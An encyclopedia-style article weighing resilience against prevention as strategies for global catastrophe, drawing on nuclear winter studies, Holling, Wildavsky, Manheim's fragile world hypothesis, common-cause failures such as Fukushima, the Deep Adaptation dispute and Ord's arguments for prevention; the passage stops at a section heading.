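# Resilience versus prevention as strategies against global catastrophe

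## What the choice between resilience and prevention means

Resilience and prevention are two strategies against global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable harm worldwide. Prevention makes such an event less likely to start. Resilience is the capacity to withstand the shock, keep vital functions going and recover. Societies build it with stockpiles, redundancy (spare means of doing the same job) and isolation (barriers that stop harm from spreading). The hazards include nuclear war, pandemics, very large volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and global warming, and some writers add artificial intelligence. Most of the dispute is about which strategy should get additional money or political effort, and whether pursuing one weakens the other.

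### A nuclear war that darkens the sky

The two strategies differ greatly in the case of a large nuclear war. Burning cities would send up soot. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, soot in the lower atmosphere settles or washes out within days or weeks. But soot that reaches the stratosphere, where air mixes little between heights, can stay for years and dim the sun worldwide. The land then cools, rainfall changes and harvests shrink, including in countries that took no part in the war. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, estimates that cooling would begin within weeks of the war and temperatures would be lowest two to three years later. Published estimates of how much soot a war would send up disagree, ranging from too little for any nuclear winter to enough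 to guarantee one.

Preventing a nuclear war means treaties, talks and safer rules for launching weapons. This work was going badly at the end of 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic weapons until it expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) gives that promise little weight because five nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The article proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor treaty. A government that put resilience first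 would spend the same years building grain reserves, testing crops in cold and dim light, and negotiating agreements to keep food moving between countries.

Once the first warheads explode, prevention in the strict sense has failed, but restraint still matters a great deal. The National Academies committee set out scenarios of one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and a ceasefire that kept a war near the low end of that range could prevent much of the worldwide loss of sunlight. Some writers treat halting a growing catastrophe as a separate layer of defence. Resilience at this stage consists of what people have already put in place, such as backup power, shelters and fire services. Nobody knows whether modern firefighting could contain the fires after a nuclear attack, especially if water mains and roads are destroyed.

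After a nuclear war, prevention can do little except avert another one, and how many survivors eat depends on resilience. Farmers could send grain to people instead of livestock, governments could open their stocks, and industry could make some food without sunlight. Jehn compares two modelling studies. Xia and colleagues assumed that food trade would stop and that farmers would adapt little, and concluded that famine might kill more people than the war itself. Rivers and colleagues assumed continued trade and fast, large-scale adaptation, and concluded that many of the famine deaths, potentially all of them, were avoidable. Much of the difference therefore comes from what the modellers assumed about human cooperation. There is reason to be cautious about the optimistic assumption. Jehn wrote with the help of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a group that develops foods that can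 be made without sunlight, and he himself calls the politics of trade after a war almost completely unexplored. At the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, speakers stressed how fragile global supply chains are. They also expected fish stocks to suffer, which would limit how far the sea could make up for lost harvests.

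### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Researchers do not agree on how many deaths make a global catastrophe. In *Climate Endgame*, a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) use "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10%. They concede that both thresholds are partly arbitrary. The 10% threshold represents a loss with some historical precedent, and the 25% threshold represents an unprecedented one. Other authors often set the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10%, or roughly 800 million deaths today.

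A global catastrophe can also be defined by its effect on the state of society rather than by the number of deaths. *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* (Baum 2018) describes it as an event that exceeds the resilience of global civilisation and may push humanity into a fundamentally different state. Under this definition, whether a shock is a catastrophe depends on how resilient society is as well as on the size of the shock. A volcanic eruption that would be a catastrophe if the world had no food reserves could cause only a very bad decade if reserves were full. However, nobody can measure the threshold in advance, because no global civilisation has ever collapsed.

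Collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of the institutions, trade and technology that support a society. People may survive it, perhaps in large numbers. The Old Kingdom of Egypt and the Akkadian Empire of Mesopotamia both collapsed about 4,200 years ago, and people went on living in both places. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, distinguishes the length of a collapse from the chance of recovering from it. A collapse could last for centuries and still end in recovery. Extinction is the death of every human being, either in the catastrophe itself or after a failed recovery.

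These distinctions matter because a measure that works against one outcome may do almost nothing against another. A refuge, for example, is a place prepared to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe. Baum reports estimates that an isolated population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have a good chance of lasting for many generations. Even the upper figure is only about five in every million people now alive, so a refuge of that size could save the species but almost nobody alive today, and it would not stop a collapse outside. A scheme to keep grain moving between continents might save billions of people and hold governments together during a decade of reduced sunlight, but it would be useless against an event that killed everyone directly.

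Measures against collapse also reduce the risk of extinction if humanity could die out slowly after a collapse from which the survivors never recover. How much they reduce it depends on how likely recovery is, which is among the most contested questions in the field. Kemp and colleagues caution that climate damage a stable society could manage might become dire for survivors trying to rebuild after a nuclear war.

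### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers break risk into parts, and the parts show where each strategy acts. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, apply the scheme to threats to human survival:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of harm, vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society likely to fail, and exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions cannot withstand the shaking (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). In the nuclear case, the hazard is the war and its soot. Exposure includes the farmland under the darkened sky, and vulnerability includes dependence on a few staple crops and just-in-time deliveries.

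Prevention acts on the hazard, while resilience acts mainly on vulnerability and exposure. Because these three factors multiply, a proportional cut in any of them lowers the total risk by the same proportion. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war has a 1% chance of breaking out each year and would kill two billion people. The expected toll is 20 million deaths a year, and halving either the chance of war or the number who would die reduces it to 10 million. However, halving the chance leaves any war that does come as deadly as before, while halving the number of deaths leaves war just as likely but may prevent it from causing civilisation to collapse. People who care most about avoiding any war will therefore weigh these outcomes differently from people who care most about avoiding collapse.

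For some hazards, only one of the two strategies can help. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings unfit for life, which would have to be prevented because no society could adapt to it. Nobody can at present stop a very large volcanic eruption, so resilience is the only option there. Both strategies can help with most hazards, and for these Liu and colleagues think the field has concentrated too much on spectacular single causes. A society with many weaknesses may succumb to a modest shock, so removing the famous hazards one at a time could leave it in nearly as much danger as before.

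Measures also don't divide into the two strategies as cleanly as the formula suggests. Some nuclear states keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, although warning systems can fail. Liu and colleagues class this as a vulnerability that states maintain deliberately for deterrence. Ending the practice would remove a vulnerability, but its main effect would be to prevent an accidental war. Kemp and colleagues add a fourth term, response, because what people do during a crisis can reduce or spread the harm.

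### Words that change meaning between fields

The term "mitigation" causes the most confusion. In climate policy it means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is prevention, while coping with the warming that still occurs is called adaptation. Liu and colleagues follow this usage. In disaster policy, "mitigation" usually means reducing the damage from floods or earthquakes, for example by raising houses above the flood line, which is much closer to resilience. Two officials can therefore both call for more mitigation and want different things. "Prevention" is a clearer word for action that makes a catastrophe less likely to start.

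"Resilience" itself has two meanings, a distinction that goes back to the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling. His *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) separated two properties that his colleagues had conflated. Stability was a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and the faster it returned, the more stable it was. Resilience was the ability to absorb change and still persist. An insect population could fluctuate widely, and so be unstable, while being very hard to wipe out. Holling's later paper, *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), called both properties resilience. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to normal. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes into a different kind of system.

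African grasslands show how a system can recover quickly from small upsets while losing its capacity to absorb large ones. Wild herds graze them in intense bursts with long gaps between. The bursts favour deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the gaps favour lusher grasses that do not, so both kinds persist. Ranchers who keep a steady, moderate number of cattle remove the bursts, and the lush grasses take over. The land yields more each year and recovers quickly from small upsets, until a drought that the old mixture would have survived turns the pasture into scrub.

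Similarly, a food system that runs smoothly on minimal stocks may recover quickly from a late ship, but that is no evidence that it could survive three failed harvests. Holling compared "fail-safe" design, which tries to prevent failure, with "safe-fail" design, which accepts that failures will happen and keeps them survivable. Writers on catastrophe who favour resilience mostly mean it in the safe-fail, ecological sense.

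The analogy with nature has limits. In one experiment that Holling cited, predatory mites and their prey fluctuated ever more violently when they could move freely through an enclosure. Both species persisted once barriers slowed their movement, because survivors elsewhere could restock the patches where a population had died out. But local populations still went extinct, and a human population could likewise be highly resilient in Holling's sense and lose most of its members. Resilience is also not always desirable. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* counts fossil fuel economies among the systems whose resistance to change does harm, and warns that preparing narrowly for one kind of shock can leave a system weaker against others.

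### How the dispute arose

People debated resilience and prevention before they used those terms. During the Cold War, governments built shelters and planned for life after a nuclear attack, and critics feared that this civil defence would tempt states to fight. Holling's 1973 article was about ecology, but other fields took up its closing claim. Managers who aim for resilience, he wrote, do not need to predict the future precisely; they need systems that can absorb events "in whatever unexpected form they may take". Lindseth's *The Pre-History of Resilience in Ecological Research* traces the idea into planning for public health emergencies and critical infrastructure. Amory and L. Hunter Lovins borrowed it early in *Brittle Power*, a book on energy security, where they credited Holling and called for a "design science of resilience".

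In the 1980s the debate turned to the risks of modern technology. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies often do better by coping with dangers as they appear than by trying to prevent them all. The idea of nuclear winter, which reached the public in 1983, supported prevention instead, because the threat to harvests worldwide was a powerful reason to prevent nuclear war. Kemp and colleagues note that the idea strengthened the movement for disarmament.

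Research on global catastrophe also leaned towards prevention as the field took shape. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, complained that most of this work neglected what would happen to the survivors, and called for much more research on adaptation and recovery. They argued that survivors might live in small communities cut off from trade, and would have to feed themselves and rebuild alone. They listed the stresses such people would face, including environmental ones like failed crops and social ones like the loss of institutions and knowledge, and asked which preparations would keep those stresses bearable. Their suggestions included storing food in places likely to have survivors, such as the highlands of the equatorial Andes, and building libraries and schools to outlast a catastrophe. They thought the effort was justified because the Earth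 may stay habitable for about a billion years, and a recovered civilisation could use that time. They called their analysis preliminary and did not estimate how likely recovery was.

Five years later Baum still found resilience neglected. He suggested that catastrophe scholars tended to come from disciplines where resilience is not prominent, and that attention went first to prevention. Official interest in the aftermath of catastrophe has since grown. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war over "days, weeks and decades", including on agriculture and economies. Its report is due in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

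Writers on the subject now hold three competing positions. Some expect prevention to fail sooner or later, so they want societies to build redundancy and isolation in advance to limit the damage when a catastrophe occurs. Others put prevention first because they think effort does the most good before a catastrophe starts, since the harm afterwards may be beyond repair. Advocates of layered defence would fund prevention, containment and survival together, arguing that any one of them can fail.

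## The case for assuming that prevention will fail

People who plan for prevention to fail argue first that a government can only prevent dangers it has identified, and has to act before they cause harm. Food reserves, spare equipment and barriers between regions, by contrast, can help against dangers that nobody has thought of. Some writers add that even a small risk becomes large if it recurs for long enough, and others argue that technology is making societies more fragile.

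### Dangers that nobody foresees

*Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (Clark 1980) bases the case for assuming that prevention will fail on past attempts to control nature. In the middle of the 20th century, the United States spent unprecedented sums on levees and other flood works. Ordinary floods became rarer, so people settled on the former flood plains. When an exceptional flood overwhelmed the works, it did more damage than any flood had done before they were built. Something similar happened in New Brunswick, Canada, with the spruce budworm. This insect normally erupts every 30 years or more, kills much of the older forest, and then dies back because it has destroyed its own habitat. Spraying in the 1950s saved the old trees, which preserved the budworm's habitat, and the insect spread through the whole province. Foresters then had to keep spraying, because stopping would have brought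 on an epidemic.

In both cases managers removed small, frequent disturbances and made rare, large ones worse. Clark concluded that managers should expect their controls to fail and design for it. He called for "soft-fail" strategies, similar to Holling's safe-fail design, that give up some efficiency so that people can cope when their assumptions are wrong. For example, a mixture of maize strains yields less in an ordinary year than a single high-yield strain, but some of it is likely to survive a new disease. American farmers planted huge areas with one such high-yield strain and lost much of the crop to a single disease.

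Clark called his essay an amateur's attempt at history, and he mostly chose cases in which control had backfired. He conceded that vaccination, for one, had done a great deal of good. His remedy also depends on institutions that notice their mistakes and adjust. That can work for floods, which recur and leave most of a country intact, but it's much harder with an event that kills a large share of humanity the first time it happens.

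Aaron Wildavsky turned the same idea into a general strategy. In his *Anticipation versus Resilience*, anticipation means that a central authority predicts and prevents dangers before they do damage, for instance by banning a drug. Resilience means coping with unanticipated dangers after they appear and learning to bounce back. His example is a drug industry that can create new medicines for new diseases. This sense of resilience is narrower than the usual one because it focuses on what people learn after the harm and largely leaves out withstanding the shock.

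Wildavsky and Wildavsky compare what the two strategies require in *Risk and Safety*. To anticipate a danger, people must know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. To be resilient, they need general resources that they can apply to unexpected problems, such as wealth, knowledge, energy, communications and capable organisations. Wildavsky objected to heavy spending on hypothetical dangers because it uses up resources that people will need for real ones.

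Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter, within days of the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident seemed to count against him, but he argued that technology becomes safer when people make mistakes and correct them, and that a rule forbidding any trial without a guarantee against error would end this learning. He also thought that guarding against every conceivable evil would be so expensive that only large organisations could afford it. These organisations would all respond to danger in the same way, so a mistaken response would be repeated everywhere.

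Helm (2018) argues more modestly in *Managing Extraordinary Risks* that there are too many possible rare events for governments to foresee and prevent each one, so general resilience that protects core needs can be especially cost-effective. A food reserve, for example, is useful after a volcanic eruption, a war or a crop disease, and its managers don't need to predict which will happen.

### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

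Wildavsky never recommended resilience alone. He accepted that prevention is the better strategy when people know what will happen and when, how to prevent it, and how much prevention is enough, and then act on that knowledge. He considered these conditions strict and thought people seldom meet them.

Under the looser test in Wildavsky's 1979 letter, a society should try to prevent only the most likely or most dangerous evils and cope with the rest as they occur. He adds that the less people trust future generations to choose wisely, the more they must prevent now. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), his book-length account of the theory, he also accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale.

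These tests lead to different conclusions about nuclear war. The looser test favours preventing it because it is among the most dangerous evils. But the strict conditions are not met, because nobody knows when or how such a war would start, or which treaty would stop it. A review from the time *Searching for Safety* was published recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and suggests that general resilience may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. This rule doesn't settle the matter either, because nuclear weapons are familiar but their failures are catastrophic.

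Wildavsky's argument is also difficult to apply to global catastrophe because he wrote mainly about drugs, chemicals and power stations, where a rich society can absorb many errors and learn from each. A large nuclear war could destroy much of the wealth, communications and organisation that make up his kind of resilience, so people would have to prepare for one without having experienced it.

### Safety barriers against unforeseen extinction

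Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, applies the argument from ignorance to "black swan extinction events", which are unforeseen events that could kill everyone. Standard risk analysis multiplies the probability of each outcome by its severity, so it can't account for outcomes nobody has thought of. Jebari therefore borrows from engineers, who expect complicated systems to fail in ways they haven't predicted.

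One of their methods is the safety factor. If calculations show that a bridge can carry 100 tons, engineers may limit the load to 50 tons, or even 10. The margin protects the bridge against any mistake in the calculations. Jebari regards the size and geographical spread of the human population as a safety factor, since few conceivable events would reach everyone. He thinks diversity may be another. Farmers have good reason to keep only the animals that grow fastest, but a herd of similar animals is more vulnerable to an unknown disease. People tend to give up such margins because the drawbacks are easier to see than the benefits.

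The other method is the safety barrier, which either prevents a failure or limits the damage. Jebari argues that each barrier should be sufficient by itself, and that the failure of one must not cause another to fail. The barriers should also differ in kind, so that whatever gets through the first does not automatically get through the second. A medieval fortress, for example, had a moat, high walls, defenders with boiling oil and sometimes a secret way out. For humanity, Jebari proposes permanently inhabited underground refuges. He supports work against nuclear proliferation and pandemics, and presents the refuges as an addition to it.

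Resilience is not always the better strategy against poorly understood threats. Baum, in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), compared both approaches in the cases of Venice during the Black Death, artificial intelligence and contact with extraterrestrials. He concluded that either approach could have been effective for Venice, but suggested that reducing the probability of the threat may work better than increasing resilience for artificial intelligence and extraterrestrials. One plausible reason is that a barrier is weaker against an intelligent opponent that can look for a way around it.

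### Small risks that recur

The argument from repetition applies even to dangers that everyone knows about. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and that this chance never changes. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is therefore:

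1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance that at least one has happened passes 50% after 69 years and 99% after about 460. If prevention cut the annual chance to 0.1%, the chance of a catastrophe within a century would drop from about 63% to about 10%, but the cumulative chance would still pass 50% after roughly 700 years. On these assumptions, imperfect prevention only postpones the catastrophe. The delay could still be very valuable, since several generations would live without a catastrophe and have time to prepare for one.

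But the conclusion that a catastrophe will happen sooner or later depends on assuming a constant risk. Suppose instead that the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every 25 years because prevention keeps improving. The chance of a catastrophe in the first century is then about 29%, and the cumulative chance never exceeds about 31% over any length of time. Catastrophe is therefore inevitable only if the annual risk stops falling or falls too slowly. Whether that happens depends on politics and technology, and can't be determined from the formula.

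The constant figure also leaves out uncertainty about the risk. Suppose researchers settle on 1% a year because they think the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The chance of a catastrophe over the century is then about 47%, rather than the 63% implied by a constant 1%. Each safe year is some evidence that the lower figure is correct, although a few decades of safety cannot rule out the higher one.

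The risk also varies from year to year. The danger of nuclear war is presumably concentrated in crises, so an average can overstate the risk in quiet years and understate it in tense ones. The risk over a century also depends on which event the 1% refers to. If nuclear war had a 1% annual chance and one such war in ten led to the collapse of civilisation, the annual risk of collapse would be 0.1%. The risk of collapse over a century would then be about 10%, which is alarming but far below 63%.

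### Fragility that grows with technology

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* gives one reason to doubt that prevention will keep reducing the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis had suggested that people might one day invent a technology that devastates civilisation by default. Manheim argues that civilisation could also collapse without any such invention, because useful technologies come to depend on each other and the whole becomes more fragile than its parts. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

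Manheim begins with a system that needs every one of its parts. If part *i* fails with probability F_i, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the system fails is:

1 − ∏(1 − F_i)

The symbol ∏ means to multiply together the terms for all the parts. If a system has 20 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, the system's chance of failing is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. This is the same calculation as for repeated risk, with parts in place of years.

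Manheim's main example is farming. A family farm once needed people to run it, a blacksmith and draught animals. It could fail if it lost any of them, but neighbours rarely had the same trouble at the same time and could lend what was missing. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet access and software on distant servers. If those servers fail, a maize farmer may be unable to run the irrigation and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed to order. Such a failure can affect many farms on the same day, so neighbours are less able to help.

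Manheim says that the hypothesis depends on several assumptions and would be refuted if any of them proved false. At least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, must keep adopting technology that makes it more efficient but less resilient. Economic growth must not make resources so plentiful that robustness becomes easy to afford. And fragility must stay hard to detect, so that some failures always come as a surprise.

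A failure becomes a collapse only if further conditions hold. People must be unable to return to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the old equipment and the workers who understood it have retired. Failures must be rare enough that people build far beyond what they could repair or replace. The failures must also spread from system to system, or strike many systems at once because they all rely on the same thing.

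Car manufacturers had tried to reduce the risks in their supply chains by buying metallic paint from several companies. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they learned that all of these companies bought their pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut. Hidden dependences like this are common. Manheim cites research on makers of consumer goods, health care firms and manufacturers, which found that 12% to 13% of a firm's direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

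Firms also have too little reason to fix the problem. Robustness is partly a public good, because it also benefits people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a factory's failure would cost its owner $10 million and other businesses another $90 million. A backup that costs $2 million and cuts the chance of failure by ten percentage points is worth $10 million to everyone together but only $1 million to the owner, who will sensibly refuse to buy it. Regulators can sometimes correct this by requiring the backup, but only if they know about the weakness.

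Moderate spending on safety may even make things worse. Manheim argues that firms will prevent many smaller failures, so nobody notices the growing dependence, and the failure that finally occurs will hit a larger and more tightly connected system. Clark had found the same pattern on flood plains.

The pigment factory and a 2019 outage at the software company Salesforce, which briefly halted sales work in several industries, show that hidden dependencies exist, but not that such failures can bring down a civilisation, since people repaired or replaced what they had lost. Manheim himself thinks the risk in farming is probably not yet critical, and he does not estimate when a collapse would happen or how likely it is.

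Manheim also discusses developments that could reverse the trend. Computing that spreads work over many machines and tolerates the loss of some can be more efficient and more robust. If new technologies of this kind came to dominate every critical field, fragility would fall. If engineers became good at predicting failures, they could add cheap, specific backups where they are needed. Computer networks are already robust by design, but Manheim cautions that this protects them only against the faults their designers expected.

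His recommendations include prevention as well as resilience. He wants funders to prioritize technologies that make systems more robust, and researchers to look for fragility and reduce it. He also thinks that restricting some technological development and improving global governance could help, both of which would act before anything fails.

### Backups that fail together

The most direct remedy for fragility is redundancy. In the system of 20 essential parts, each part could have one backup that also has a 1% chance of failing. If all failures are independent, a part and its backup both fail only 0.01% of the time. Doubling the parts therefore cuts the chance that the whole system fails from 18% to 0.2%, a factor of about 90.

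It is hard to make safeguards independent, however. Suppose a hospital has three emergency generators, each of which fails 10% of the times it is needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%. But if a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables all three, such as a flood or bad fuel, then shared causes stop them all 1% of the time. Their other failures coincide a little under 0.1% of the time, so the hospital loses all its power about 1.1% of the time, more than ten times as often as its engineers would calculate if they assumed independence.

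This is a common-cause failure, in which several backups fail at once because they share a weakness. A fourth generator with the same weakness would only reduce the figure from about 1.1% to 1.0%, because the shared cause would disable it too. Replacing one of the original three with a generator that is equally unreliable but does not share the weakness would reduce the figure to about 0.2%. Making barriers different in kind, as Jebari demands, therefore matters more than adding more of them, at least once there are a few.

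The nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, in which three reactors melted down, is a well-known case of prevention failing. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as designed and powered the pumps that cooled the reactors. Less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea defences. It flooded most of the generators, many of which stood in basements, and ruined switchgear and batteries. A few air-cooled generators stayed dry but could not deliver power because the water had reached the electrical panels that connected them to the plant.

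Each reactor at Fukushima Daiichi had more than one backup generator, so a mechanical fault in one would not have mattered. But the generators and their connections shared a low-lying site by the sea, and the 2011 tsunami disabled nearly all of them. One air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor kept working, and operators used it to cool both that reactor and the fifth. It kept working because it did not need seawater for cooling and because both it and its electrical connections stayed dry.

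Using different suppliers does not guarantee this sort of difference. Manheim describes Spectre, a family of security flaws in computer processors. Many processors save time by guessing which instruction will come next and starting on it early. All the chips that used this general technique were open to closely related attacks, whichever company had made them.

Plans for surviving a global catastrophe can fail if their backups share a weakness. Grain reserves in ten countries could all fail together if they all need imported diesel to move the grain. Harvests in North America, Europe and Asia can compensate for each other after a regional drought, but soot in the stratosphere would dim the sun over all of them. Planning backups therefore has to start with what the catastrophe would do everywhere at once, which requires some of the foresight that the argument from ignorance says people lack.

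### Planning for a collapse that is already coming

Clark, Wildavsky, Jebari and Manheim all treat catastrophe as a possibility. But in *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Jem Bendell, a professor at the University of Cumbria in England, told people who work on sustainability that he believed climate change had made the near-term collapse of society inevitable, and invited them to reconsider their work and lives. He published the paper through his own institute after an academic journal asked for major changes he was unwilling to make. Readers downloaded it more than half a million times in the following year.

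Bendell defines collapse as the uneven ending of people's normal sources of food, security, pleasure, identity, meaning and hope. This is looser than defining it as the loss of institutions, trade and technology, and it could describe anything from severe hardship to mass death. In answers to readers that summer, he wrote that he had tried to reconcile himself to seeing collapse in the West in less than ten years. He called this a thought experiment, not a prediction, and hoped he was wrong.

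He organises preparation around four questions: what people most value and want to keep (resilience, in his special sense), what they should give up to avoid making matters worse (relinquishment), what older practices they could bring back (restoration), and with what and whom they should make peace (reconciliation). Some of his practical suggestions would suit any plan for a food crisis, such as that governments prepare to ration food and perhaps close farms that feed grain to livestock. He also proposes electronic payments outside the private banks, so that trade could continue if the financial system failed, and desalination plants across Europe.

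Bendell distinguishes this from survivalism, in which a few people try to outlast everyone else. He doubts it would work even for them. In June 2018 he and some friends toured projects where people had chosen to live off the land. One was near Rafina in Greece, and a month later that area was at the centre of deadly fires.

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020) attacked the climate science behind the forecast in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. All three belonged to the climate movement. *Is Deep Adaptation flawed science?*, a shorter version of their criticism in The Ecologist, describes them as a doctoral student in plasma physics, a researcher at a climate laboratory and a graduate who had studied plant ecology. None was a senior climate scientist, but several climate scientists checked their claims.

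Much of Nicholas and colleagues' case concerns two feedbacks, in which warming causes more warming. Bendell had cited the scientist Peter Wadhams, who expected an Arctic summer without sea ice within a few years and thought it would add 50% to the warming from human carbon dioxide. Nicholas and colleagues replied that ice-free summers would add only about 0.15°C to global temperatures. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, but the Arctic still had summer ice in 2020.

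The other feedback was methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, escaping from frozen deposits under the Arctic seabed. Scientific reviews considered a catastrophic release unlikely this century, partly because microbes consume much of the gas before it leaves the water. Nicholas and colleagues put emissions from permafrost and these deposits at about 2 to 10 million tons a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels. Human decisions therefore still controlled most of the warming.

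They also pointed out that a process can be non-linear, meaning out of proportion to its cause, without being unstoppable. A person's height rises non-linearly with age, for example, but stops rising in adulthood. Bendell had treated non-linear changes in the climate as a sign that they were beyond control. He also gave very little explanation of how warming would make societies collapse. One scenario in his paper, in which collapse causes nuclear power stations to melt down and humanity dies out, came from Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist who had predicted in 2008 that civilisation would end by 2018.

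The critics rejected the claim that collapse was both near and inevitable. They still thought some form of collapse was plausible if governments failed to act, and they agreed that even rapid emissions cuts would have to come with major adaptation.

Bendell had already put the paper to climate scientists. *The worst argument to try to win* (2020) reports that comments from Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Wolfgang Knorr of Lund University led to two minor corrections and two clarifications, none of which Bendell considered material. He replied to Nicholas and colleagues in openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, where he counted 26 misrepresentations in their essay. He denied having claimed that large amounts of methane were already escaping from the Arctic seabed. He also denied opposing emissions cuts, and pointed out that the original paper had called them "more critical than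 ever". He added that Deep Adaptation had become a broad movement whose members disagreed about whether collapse was inevitable. Four years later, Bendell complained in *Staying Curious During Collapse* that people were still using Nicholas and colleagues' 2020 essay to dismiss the subject.

The reply is strong on emissions, where his record is clear, but weaker on whether collapse is inevitable. In the abstract of his revised edition of July 2020, he still states his belief that it is, but he concedes that the paper does not prove it, since a proof would also have to deal with social, economic and political factors. The abstract also describes collapse as "likely, inevitable or already unfolding", three claims with very different implications.

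Most of Bendell's practical proposals do not depend on collapse being certain. A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of severe food shortages would have good reason to prepare for rationing and to keep payments working. Certainty matters more to the choice between prevention and resilience, because cutting emissions might prevent a collapse that is only possible but could at best delay an inevitable one or make it less severe.

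## The case for preventing catastrophe first

Advocates of prevention reply to Wildavsky that people can learn from an error only if enough of them survive it. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) focuses on existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent dystopia. He writes that these risks "require foresight rather than trial and error", so humanity needs institutions that can prevent every such catastrophe for as long as the species lasts.

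### When the first error is final

Trial and error gives people evidence about what goes wrong and a reason to fix it. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that pinning down a 1% risk might take a thousand trials, of which about ten would end badly. Nobody can run such trials on the end of civilisation, so planners have to reason from indirect evidence and win political support without a past disaster to point to. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord observed that it is very hard to keep up spending on defences once memories of the last disaster fade.

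Ord's main example is from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its captain, who thought that war might already have begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the group. But this one carried the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, so the captain needed his consent too, and Arkhipov refused. Ord concedes that the captain might not have gone through with it. Still, requiring one more person's consent took almost no resources and may have prevented a nuclear war, whose damage no food reserve could have undone. The requirement applied on that submarine only by luck, which Ord doubts humanity can rely on forever.

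Nick Bostrom put numbers on the stakes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10^16 people have yet to live. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred million lives. The calculation gives full weight to people who may never exist, a weighting many philosophers dispute. It also doesn't favour prevention over resilience, because a refuge that kept the species going could protect the same future generations.

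The people alive today are a stronger reason to put prevention first. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg use "resilience" narrowly, to mean whatever stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. By that standard, resilience succeeds if a few thousand people survive and eventually rebuild, even if billions die. Resilience in a broader sense also includes saving lives during the catastrophe, but if a catastrophe would kill four billion people and excellent preparations saved half of them, two billion would still die. Prevention would save all four billion. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also want to invest in resilience, but they call avoiding catastrophe altogether "the most desirable outcome".

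Turchin's *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) calls prevention Plan A and survival Plan B. It puts prevention first because prevention acts closest to the cause, so people can still turn to survival if it fails. Turchin also thinks prevention is simpler and more likely to succeed than survival, but he recommends preparing both plans at the same time.

The argument that the first error is final is weaker for catastrophes from which civilisation could recover. Ord excludes "new dark ages" from his subject unless they are permanent. The survivors of a war that killed a tenth of humanity could learn a great deal from it, as Wildavsky would expect. The main reason to prevent such a war is that so many people would die.

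### The vulnerable world hypothesis

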